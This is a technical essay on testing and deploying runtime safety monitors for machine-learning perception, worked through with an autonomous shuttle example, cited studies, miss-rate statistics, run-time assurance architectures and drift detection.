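Two studies from 2024 illustrate the difference between a random split and a held-out condition. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, worked at the University of York on a classifier of speed-limit signs. They took 4,110 small photographs, on which the classifier was 98% accurate, and added artificial haze and blur at five levels each, counting zero as a level. That gave 25 combinations and 102,750 images. They then measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and labelled all its images accordingly:

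| Classifier's accuracy on the combination | Label | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | Drive normally | 15 |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the speed | 7 |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over | 3 |

A second network learned to predict the label from the image. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for a monitor that always answered "drive normally". But Vardal and colleagues had shuffled the images before splitting them 80:20, so all 25 combinations appeared in both the training and test data. An average of about 20 of the 25 versions of each photograph were in the training data. The 92% therefore shows only that a network can recognise amounts of haze and blur it was trained on. To test the network outside that range, they could, for example, have trained it on the 20 combinations without the strongest haze and tested it on the other five.

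The labels also describe combinations rather than individual images. "Drive normally" could be the correct answer for a combination even if the classifier misread up to 30% of its signs. Vardal and colleagues present the work as an initial demonstration and plan more realistic tests.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues studied classifiers that withhold an answer when it seems likely to be wrong, so that the rest of the system can respond safely. Three of their datasets were tables of measurements from computer networks, software services and a control system. The classifiers had to tell normal operation from attacks, errors or component failures. The researchers reserved some kinds of these problems, including three kinds of network attack and an oil leak, for the test data, where they made up between 8% and 20% of the cases.

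The results varied widely. On the network data, one classifier was wrong in 12.3% of cases. Checking both its inputs and its outputs reduced this to 2.3%, but withheld 24% of all answers, most of which would have been correct. On the control-system data, an input check alone reduced another classifier's wrong answers from 12.6% to 0.13%, and over 99% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong. The input check was itself a classifier that sorted inputs into familiar and unknown. Such a classifier normally learns from examples of both, so the near-perfect result may depend on how closely its examples of unknown inputs resembled the oil leak.

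### Leaving the threshold alone

The engineers should set the alarm threshold using data from inside the range and keep it unchanged for every test. Nobody will reset it when fog arrives in service, so results from a threshold chosen to suit the fog recordings would not show how the monitor will perform with passengers aboard. If the shuttle is supposed to recognise fog and switch thresholds by itself, the test has to include the switching.

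Zoppi and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold matters. They first withheld every answer with a confidence of 0.8 or less. On the network data, this rule withheld 62% of one classifier's answers and 0.1% of another's. They also set each classifier's threshold separately to withhold 15% of its answers on validation data. On the test data, which included the unfamiliar failures, these thresholds withheld between 4% and 21%.

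Researchers often report a measure that avoids the threshold altogether. The *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. But because it depends only on the order of the scores, it does not change if every score falls or rises together. Suppose the shuttle's monitor raises an alarm at 0.5 and scores four inadequate and four adequate moments in each condition:

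| Condition | Scores when inadequate | Scores when adequate | AUROC | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Fog | 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Low sun | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ranking is perfect in all three conditions, but the monitor is useless in two of them.

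With more realistic scores, too, AUROC can stay the same while the installed threshold misses many more inadequate moments. Suppose the scores for adequate and inadequate moments follow two bell curves of equal width. A monitor that catches 95% of inadequate moments with 5% false alarms then has an AUROC of 0.99. If fog lowers every score by 1.4 standard deviations, the AUROC is still 0.99, but the monitor catches only 60% of inadequate moments at the same threshold. A high AUROC in fog shows that the score still helps distinguish adequate from inadequate moments, so a separate threshold for fog might work, but it doesn't show that the installed threshold works.

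### Misses, false alarms and warning time

For each condition and severity, the engineers should count misses and false alarms separately and record how early each alarm came. The shuttle needs about four seconds to react and stop gently. An alarm one second before perception becomes inadequate is too late, so the engineers should count it as a miss.

An average warning time can hide late alarms. If half the alarms in fog come eleven seconds before the failure and half come one second before, the average is six seconds, but half the alarms are too late. The share of failures with at least four seconds' warning is more useful.

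### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Misses and false alarms do not show what the monitor does for the whole system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Let *S* be a score for how safely things go after a given input, and *M* a score for how much of its task the system completes. Averaged over the test inputs,

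safety gain = *S* with the monitor − *S* without it,

residual hazard = *S* with perfect perception − *S* with the monitor,

availability cost = *M* without the monitor − *M* with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that the system would have without a monitor.

In the simplest version, each wrong output the monitor accepts counts as one unit of hazard, and each correct output it rejects counts as one unit of lost availability. In the shuttle's 10,000 dry moments, the monitor caught 190 of the 200 in which perception was inadequate and raised 490 false alarms. The safety gain is 190 in 10,000, or 1.9%. The fog figures below assume that perception is inadequate 40% of the time and that the monitor still raises an alarm in 5% of the moments when perception is adequate.

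| Conditions | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, catches 95% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Fog, catches 60% | 24% | 16% | 3% |
| Fog, catches 5% | 2% | 38% | 3% |

The monitor in the last row is useless, but its safety gain is slightly higher than the good monitor's on a dry day. Fog creates so many failures that even random alarms catch some. A test report should therefore never give the safety gain without the residual hazard.

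The simple version also treats every error as equally dangerous and every false alarm as equally short. Suppose each moment lasts one second and each false alarm stops the shuttle for 20 seconds. If the 490 false alarms came one at a time, they would add 9,800 seconds of stopped time to every 10,000 seconds of driving, and the shuttle would lose about half its time, compared with the 4.9% in the table.

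Guerin and colleagues found a similar gap in a driving simulator. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the monitor stopped the car when it detected an anomaly. Most runs used artificially damaged camera images. The monitor scored well on individual images, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. However, it prevented only half of the collisions, and the car lost 80% of its driving time because each alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

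Another of their examples was a drone choosing an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on each candidate site separately, but about a third when judged by where the drone actually landed. When the monitor rejected a safe site, the drone sometimes had no other and opened its parachute wherever it was. The shuttle's engineers can get figures for the whole system by replaying each test run with and without the monitor.

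### Newer results by condition and severity

Later researchers have adopted the three measures. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* provided the framework for *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which benchmarks a monitor for driving perception and counts unnecessary interventions as lost availability. Dario and colleagues (2026) applied the measures to their runway network and broke the results down by type and severity of image damage. They counted the network as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, misplaced it or reported a false one. Some of their results, as percentages of all images in each test, were:

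| Test images | Network wrong | OOD detector: residual hazard | OOD detector: availability cost | Error predictor: residual hazard | Error predictor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 20.2 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| Fog, mild | 24.2 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 19.2 | 7.6 |
| Fog, strong | 29.3 | 1.2 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 9.0 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 32.7 | 13.4 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
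| Frosted blur, strong | 40.7 | 12.4 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 10.4 |
| Noise, strong | 81.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 76.9 | 8.5 |

On undamaged images, the error predictor seems the better choice because it left about the same hazard as the OOD detector while reducing availability less than half as much. Under strong noise, however, it caught only 6% of the network's errors and rejected 46% of the correct outputs, so an alarm made it more likely that the network was right. An engineer who tested only on undamaged images would have chosen the monitor that fails badly in noise.

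The OOD detector left no hazard under strong noise because it rejected every image. It left much more hazard in mild fog than in strong fog, and more under medium frosted blur than under strong. Testing only at the highest severity would have missed the conditions where the detector was weakest.

Using several monitors together helped catch errors but reduced availability. On the undamaged images, the ODD monitor, OOD detector and error predictor together caught nearly half of the network's errors but rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

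### Synthetic fog

The fog in that experiment was artificial, as was the haze in the York study. The York method blends every pixel with a fixed haze colour:

new value = (1 − ε) × old value + ε × haze colour.

The same ε applies to the whole image, but in real fog the haze increases with distance. If fog replaces half of an object's light at 20 metres, it replaces about 16% at 5 metres and 97% at 100 metres. Uniform haze could therefore make a nearby pedestrian too faint and leave a distant one too clear. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that real disturbances are not uniform and plan to study this.

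*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared how networks that label every pixel of a street scene perform on artificially damaged images and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The networks' average score over all the artificial damage had a correlation of 0.759 with their score on the real photographs. The correlation between scores on synthetic fog and real fog was only 0.349, so one explained about 12% of the variation in the other. Scores on synthetic frost predicted scores on real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680.

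*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) concludes that artificial damage is a reliable proxy for comparing networks and that researchers need not photograph conditions such as fog, even though it reports weak correlations for fog and brightness. That is too optimistic for a safety test, because a correlation can indicate which network will do better in real fog, but two networks can keep their order while both become much worse. To learn how often the shuttle's monitor misses failures in fog, its engineers need at least some recordings of real fog. They can then check whether synthetic fog produces similar numbers of misses and false alarms.

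Departures from the calibrated range can also occur together. Two kinds of damage at five levels each gave the York researchers 25 combinations. Five kinds would give 3,125, and applying each combination to 4,110 photographs would produce nearly 13 million images. Engineers can generate that many images but cannot collect that many real ones, so they have to decide which combinations are likely enough to test.

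### How many cases a claim needs

A monitor that misses none of 300 failures in fog could still have a true miss rate above zero. If the miss rate is *p* and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 4.9%, so the result supports a miss rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. When a test finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of failures tested.

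| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The cases have to be failures of the monitored component. On dry days, perception is inadequate in 2% of moments, so finding 300 such cases requires about 15,000 moments. The moments have to be far enough apart to count as independent, so 300 frames from one failure count as one case.

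Making a separate claim for each condition requires more failures to test the monitor on. Four departures at three severities make twelve claims, which need about 3,600 failures in total. Even then, if the monitor's true miss rate were 1% in all twelve tests, there would be a 45% chance that at least one test showed no misses. To have 95% confidence in all twelve claims together, the engineers would need 546 failures for each.

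In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure rate and that developers then calculate the sample size in advance. Both rules make it harder to adjust the claim to fit the results. But their method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that requires far more cases than necessary when failures are rare. Ruling out a 1% miss rate after seeing no misses would take about 15,000 cases with this bound, compared with 299 with an exact calculation. For their example target of one failure in a billion, even the exact calculation requires about 4.6 billion cases without a failure at their 99% confidence level.

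If the test finds a miss and the engineers repair the monitor, they have to restart the count with new cases, because the old 300 cannot show that the repair works in general.

### What the test report should state

An assessor needs to know what the engineers tested. The test report should state the versions of the monitor and the monitored component, the threshold and the data used to set it, and how the engineers established ground truth. It should also state how they separated training data from test data, and whether anyone saw the test results before the final run.

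Levy and Perl add up the risk of a system by weighting the failure rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs. The shuttle's report can include such a total, but rare conditions almost disappear in it. The results for each condition should therefore come first, including the conditions that nobody tested. For the shuttle, the part on misses might look like this, with late alarms counted as misses:

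| Condition | Evidence | Failures tested | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | Real drives | 300 | 15 | 7.6% |
| Light rain | Real drives | 300 | 24 | 11% |
| Fog, 50 m visibility | Real drives | 60 | 24 | 51% |
| Darkness | None | 0 | – | 100% |
| New camera network | None | 0 | – | 100% |
| Planner chooses by the score | None | 0 | – | 100% |

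The report needs similar entries for false alarms and for how often perception is inadequate in each condition, because the miss rate alone does not determine how far an assessor can trust the monitor when it raises no alarm. If the engineers had agreed beforehand to accept a miss rate of up to 12%, the evidence would support relying on the monitor in dry daylight and light rain. In fog, the measured miss rate of 40% is far too high. The last three rows show 100% because there were no cases in those conditions, so the monitor could be missing everything.

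## Deciding what the system does when the monitor may be wrong

The shuttle's monitor misses some failures, especially in fog, and most of its dry-weather alarms are false. The monitor can still make the shuttle safer if the engineers design the response to allow for both kinds of error.

### Run-time assurance

Aircraft engineers have a similar problem with software that they cannot certify in the usual way, such as a neural-network autopilot. One solution is *run-time assurance*, in which a monitor watches the uncertified software while it flies the aircraft. If the software misbehaves, a switch hands control to a simpler function that the engineers have verified. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha later summed up as using simplicity to control complexity.

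The standards organisation ASTM International published a version for unmanned aircraft under the number F3269. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) divides the system into five parts:

| Part | Task | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, without the usual certification evidence | Camera network and driving controller |
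| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other parts use them | Comparison of wheel speed with laser measurements |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects which function has control | Error predictor |
| Switch | Passes on the commands of the selected function | Switch in front of the steering and brakes |
| Recovery function (the fallback) | Keeps the vehicle in a safe state | Gentle stop |

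ASTM requires evidence of rigorous development for every part except the complex function. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, those parts must meet the assurance level required for the complex function's task. This is a problem for learned monitors, because a neural network that predicts errors is probably as hard to certify as the network it monitors. The shuttle's engineers could keep the error predictor for early warnings and add a braking-distance check, which is much easier to verify.

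F3269 also allows a person to act as the fallback. On the shuttle, this would be a remote operator, who would have about four seconds to understand the situation and respond. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act.

The arrangement works only in conditions that both the monitor and the fallback can handle. If a condition lacks either one, Nagarajan and colleagues would have the engineers add it or prohibit operation in that condition. The shuttle fails this check in fog because the monitor misses too much. It might also fail the check on an icy hill, even with a perfect monitor, because the brakes might not hold it.

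ASTM lists easier upgrades of the complex function as a benefit of the architecture. Engineers still have to remeasure detection coverage after an upgrade, because coverage can fall as the controller improves.

### Keeping a fallback available

A vehicle can reach a position from which its fallback no longer works. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* presents a controller that avoids such positions. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

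The fallback-safe version makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the perception network's estimates. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain accurate when perception fails, such as speed, and must end in a *recovery set*, the states in which the vehicle can stay safe without perception. A drone's fallback plan, for example, could end with it landed in a field. Both plans begin with the same action, so after taking it the vehicle can still follow either one. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the vehicle carries out the fallback plan it already has.

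The paper proves that the vehicle stays safe if it starts with a valid pair of plans, disturbances such as wind stay within stated limits, and the monitor raises its alarm before any perception error exceeds the tolerance. Engineers choose the tolerance. A larger one makes normal driving more cautious, because the plans must allow for larger errors, while a smaller one triggers the fallback more often.

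In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The fallback-safe controller kept a landing place available on the near side and slowed down until it found a plan that reached the far side, and only then crossed. A second controller flew normally, looked for a landing plan only after perception failed, and crash-landed on the road. The simulated monitor was perfect, so the experiment tested only the planning.

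The taxiing aircraft had a fallible monitor, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centreline, and it always did in tests with a calibration that allowed a 10% risk of failure. More than 80% of the runs in which it braked would otherwise have ended in failure. Since false alarms were rare, most of the unnecessary stops probably followed real perception errors that would have been harmless. The 10% guarantee weakens under distribution shift.

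Suppose the shuttle's loop crosses a tram line, where a stationary shuttle would be in danger. Its stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the half second that the monitor and brakes need to react, and *a* the gentle braking of 1.5 metres per second squared. At 5 metres per second (18 km/h) this comes to 10.8 metres, and at 2 metres per second to 2.3 metres. A fallback-safe controller would slow down as it approached the tracks, so that it could always stop short of them. It would cross only when it had a way to reach the far side without the camera, perhaps by using the laser.

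### Switching early enough

F3269 distinguishes the bound that the vehicle must not cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. If the shuttle must never come within 1 metre of an obstacle, the threshold at full speed has to be at least 11.8 metres. With a threshold of 1 metre, every alarm would be correct but would come too late to keep the shuttle from crossing the bound. Another 0.3 seconds of image processing would add 1.5 metres to the required threshold.

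Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, show what a late response can cost. Their simulated car received faulty commands that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its travel budget. Each of these could happen without a collision. They ran every monitor 108 times:

| Monitor | Detection rate for mission faults | Missions completed | Average fallbacks per run |
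|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex monitor of driving safety | 0% | 44% | 1.4 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 41% | 44% | 30 |
| Monitor that predicts the mission's progress | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

The simplex monitor detected none of the mission faults because it checked only for driving hazards such as collisions. The current-state monitor detected faults, but often intervened after the mission was in trouble, so the car completed no more missions than it did without a monitor. The predictive monitor rejected commands before the car carried them out. These results are about completing missions rather than avoiding injuries, but a safety monitor that responds too late has the same weakness.

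### Unknown conditions and partial restrictions

A monitor can also be unable to give a valid result, because it has crashed, its data have not arrived or the shuttle has left the calibrated range. If the software treats "no alarm" as permission to drive, the shuttle will keep driving in all of these cases. The cautious design lets the shuttle drive only on a current "safe" result and treats "unknown" as an alarm. The drawback is that the shuttle would stop whenever it rained until somebody had calibrated the monitor for rain.

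Engineers can reduce this cost by restricting the shuttle in steps. F3269 allows several recovery functions, so that the vehicle loses its abilities gradually, and the fallback in Tsai and Hariri's simulation kept the car in its lane at a lower speed. For the shuttle, the steps might be:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Inside the calibrated range, no alarm | Drive at up to 18 km/h |
| Outside the calibrated range, laser working normally | Drive at up to 7 km/h |
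| No result from the monitor | Stop gently at the nearest safe place |
| Alarm from the error predictor | Stop gently |
| Laser detects an obstacle within the gentle stopping distance | Brake as hard as necessary |

Driving slowly helps when the camera network can detect pedestrians only at short range. If fog hides everything beyond 5 metres, the shuttle can stop in time for a stationary pedestrian from speeds of up to about 11 km/h. Driving slowly does not help if the network cannot recognise a pedestrian even at close range, so the engineers have to test each step separately.

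Designers can also restrict the route, for example by having the vehicle avoid a west-facing street in the hour before sunset. A fixed rule like this is safer than letting the planner look for streets with high monitor scores, because the planner would tend to pick streets that the monitor wrongly scores too high.

The engineers also need a rule for returning to normal driving. ASTM lets the monitor give control back once the complex function behaves acceptably again. But if the score hovers around the alarm threshold, control can switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. To prevent this, the shuttle could wait until the score has stayed well below the threshold for ten seconds before resuming normal driving. The fallback-safe controller avoids chattering by never resuming normal operation after an alarm. That is acceptable for one simulated run but hard to accept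 for a daily shuttle service.

### The cost of a false alarm

Stopping can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no response is safe for every machine, since a robot that stops abruptly may fall if it is balancing or drop a load it is carrying. On the shuttle, a hard stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause a rear-end collision.

Of the 680 alarms in 10,000 dry moments, 190 are correct, and in about one in a hundred of those, somebody is in the shuttle's way. If the shuttle would otherwise hit them, stopping at every alarm prevents about 1.9 collisions. If each alarm causes a separate hard stop and one hard stop in a hundred injures somebody, the stops cause 6.8 injuries, and the shuttle would be safer without the monitor. Gentle stops that injure somebody once in 10,000 times would cause about 0.07 injuries.

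In general, if a collision and a fall are equally serious, stopping at an alarm reduces harm when

p × h > s,

where *p* is the probability that the alarm is correct, *h* the chance of a collision if the shuttle drives on with inadequate perception, and *s* the chance that the stop injures somebody. Here *p* is 28% and *h* is 1%, so stopping is worthwhile only if *s* is below 0.28%. A doubtful alarm therefore justifies a gentle response, and hard braking should require stronger evidence, such as an obstacle that the laser has measured.

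### Why failure rates do not multiply

Suppose the shuttle's perception fails once per 1,000 km and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these failures. Unhandled failures then occur once per 100,000 km. The calculation is correct as long as the 1 in 100 describes the failures that actually occur:

unhandled failures per km = failures per km × P(monitor misses | perception has failed).

Suppose low sun shines into the camera that the network and the monitor share. If the glare impairs both and the monitor misses half of the network's failures, a failure goes unhandled once per 2,000 km instead of once per 100,000 km.

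Glare can matter even if it causes only a few of the failures. If it causes 2% of them, and the monitor misses half of those and 1% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.98%. Unhandled failures then occur about once per 50,000 km, twice as often as in the original calculation. A test with few glare cases could easily fail to detect this increase.

A second monitor with a different sensor helps to the extent that the two monitors make their errors at different times. Suppose each misses 5% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of adequate moments:

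| Rule for stopping | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor raises an alarm | 0.25% | 5% | 9.75% | 5% |
| Both monitors raise an alarm | 9.75% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |

Stopping when either of two monitors raises an alarm reduces misses but usually adds false alarms, so this rule suits a gentle stop better than a hard one.

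Using different designs does not guarantee independent errors. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) discusses systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. If each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), we cannot simply multiply the two rates and conclude that both fail on 1 in a million. Experiments have shown that this calculation is wrong even when separate teams develop the channels, and one explanation is that some demands are difficult for any design.

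Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, each channel fails on 10% of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall. Even if they fail independently on the difficult demands, both fail on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000. If θ is the chance that a channel fails on a given demand, and it is the same for both channels,

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

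Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. The variance shows how much harder some demands are than others.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. One of them had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults, so it had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might be able to claim that its design has no faults.

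Let *p_A* be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *p_B* the probability that the simple channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that it contains some fault that could make it fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The two probabilities can be multiplied because *p_B* is the probability that B is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. Whether B contains a fault is settled before the demand arrives, and once *p_A* is known, finding one would not change the chance that A fails on the next random demand. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. If A fails on 1 in 1,000 demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

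This number is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails, and a 1% chance that B is imperfect and the system fails on as many as 1 in 1,000 demands.

An assessor does not know *p_A* or *p_B* exactly, and a reason to doubt one may also be a reason to doubt the other. For example, the assessor might think there is a 10% chance that the whole project was careless, which would make both values 11 times as high as in a careful project. If the averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1%, the bound rises to about 1 in 31,000. Littlewood and Rushby derive a conservative bound that allows for this dependence and needs only three estimates, under assumptions they consider plausible.

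The shuttle's error predictor cannot serve as channel B because it is known to miss failures. Its probability of being imperfect, *p_B*, is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than the failure rate of the camera network alone. The braking-distance check is a better candidate because engineers can specify it in a few lines and prove that the software follows the specification.

Even then, the proof applies only to the specification and range that the engineers verified. The check may brake whenever the laser measures an obstacle within the stopping distance, as specified, but the shuttle may still hit a pedestrian whom the laser missed in fog, or slide into one on ice. Littlewood and Rushby define "perfect" as free of critical failures in operation, and warn that the documented safety properties may be wrong. So *p_B* has to include the chance that the specification omits something important,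 and a proof of the software does not reduce that chance. Moving from dry roads to fog or ice can increase both *p_A* and *p_B*.

Sensor data can also be a weak point. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident involving an Airbus A330 whose software for filtering spikes in angle-of-attack data used a poor algorithm and had no diverse backup. If the shuttle's braking check and its driving controller both rely on the same faulty laser filter, proving the braking logic correct will not prevent the failure.

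### Combining confidence from several monitors

Engineers may want to use several monitors to produce one number for how safe the shuttle is. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the outputs of calibrated monitors that check a safety proof's assumptions into a single confidence that the proof applies.

Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent, both hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. An equally weighted average would give 0.85, which must be too high, since the two assumptions cannot both hold more often than the less likely one does.

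Ruchkin and colleagues assume that the two assumptions are independent once the combined confidence is known. They describe this as conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation. But the effect of a shared cause depends on whether the system needs both assumptions or only one:

| | Independent | Violations overlap as much as possible | Violations never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
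| Both assumptions must hold | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| One is enough, as with redundant sensors | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When the proof needs both assumptions to hold, multiplying their probabilities gives too low a result if they share a cause of failure. With redundant sensors, assuming independence leads to overconfidence, because the true chance that both fail is 10%, not 2%. These calculations assume that the monitors' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are correct. If glare also misleads the monitors, those probabilities may be too high, and combining them differently won't correct that.

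The theory also requires each monitor to contain all the relevant information about its own assumption, so that the combined confidence adds no further information about it. One of the error bounds on the product also requires that knowing the combined confidence not increase the variance of either monitor's output. Ruchkin and colleagues prove their bounds only for the case of two assumptions.

They tested the method on two simulated systems. An underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. In each case, one monitor checked whether the system was in a state that the proof covered and the other whether it behaved like the verified model. The calibration errors for predicting safety were:

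| Method | Car: expected error | Car: largest overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: expected error | Underwater vehicle: largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
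| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

A negative value for the largest overconfidence means the method was too cautious in all ten confidence bins. Logistic regression, which learns from data how to weight the two monitors, did best overall. It needs recordings of both monitors at the same moments, whereas the product works with monitors that separate teams have calibrated. A fifth method, based on Bayes' rule, was best at ranking safe and unsafe cases for the underwater vehicle but was badly overconfident for the car.

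The experiments are a weak test of shared causes, because nothing in them affected both monitors at once, as glare could. The researchers drew the car's starting position and the steepness of the hill separately, and gave the underwater vehicle a 33% chance of a stuck fin regardless of where it started.

Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. This made the combined confidence cautious in every bin for the underwater vehicle, but for the car its largest overconfidence fell only from 0.180 to 0.176. The car's model monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was at least 90%, which is when a vehicle would normally keep driving. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning instead of basing the final decision about safety on it. The shuttle could slow down when the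 confidence falls, but a high value should never override the braking-distance check.

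## Checking the monitor's calibration during operation

The shuttle's response to an alarm depends on error rates that its engineers measured before release, and those rates can change in service. One sign of a change is that the inputs no longer resemble the calibration data, which software can detect within seconds or minutes. Another is that the monitor is wrong more often than it was during calibration, which the engineers can discover only after they establish what happened.

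A change in the inputs is weak evidence that the monitor is no longer calibrated, because an unfamiliar image may be easy for both the network and the monitor. Outcomes are much better evidence, but they become known late. When the monitor raises no alarm, they may never be known unless somebody checks.

### Comparing recent inputs with old ones

SafeML is a collection of measures that compare recent inputs with trusted data using the *empirical cumulative distribution function*, which gives the share of the data at or below each value. Suppose 20% of the shuttle's calibration images have a brightness of 80 or less, but 65% of the images from the last ten minutes do. The gap at 80 is 0.45, and one common distance measure is the largest such gap at any value.

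*Keep your Distance* (2022) describes how to compare inputs with the training data during operation. Software collects recent inputs in a buffer, measures their distance from the training data and uses repeated random resampling to check that the result is not due to chance. The system trusts the network's decision if the distance is below a threshold, and an operator steps in if it is too large. Earlier work on SafeML had found that a classifier's accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a later version that compares values inside the network instead of raw inputs.

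The shuttle's engineers should compare recent images with the monitor's calibration data rather than the network's training data, which may include rain and darkness in which nobody calibrated the monitor. They also have to choose how many recent images to keep in the buffer. A larger buffer lets them detect smaller changes but takes longer to fill. Comparing images will not reveal that a software update has replaced the camera network, because the update doesn't change the images.

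### Betting that the inputs have changed

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses conformal calibration to detect unfamiliar images. A learned model scores each image for strangeness, and the image's *p-value* is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

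An alarm at every p-value below 0.01 would therefore flag about 1% of ordinary images. At 20 images a second, that is one false alarm every five seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos instead combine many p-values in a *martingale*, which works like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that small p-values will be common. Each p-value multiplies the money by

ε × p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. For evenly spread p-values the average factor is exactly 1, so the gambler has no advantage. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would turn 1 into 125. (Cai and Koutsoukos average the result over all values of ε, so they do not have to pick one.)

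The martingale test assumes that images are independent, but successive camera images are not. Koutsoukos warns in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that with such images the martingale grows continuously even under familiar conditions. One slightly unusual street produces hundreds of small p-values. He therefore uses only a short window of recent images. This makes the detector usable, but the 1-in-20 limit on false alarms no longer applies, so engineers have to find the alarm threshold by experiment.

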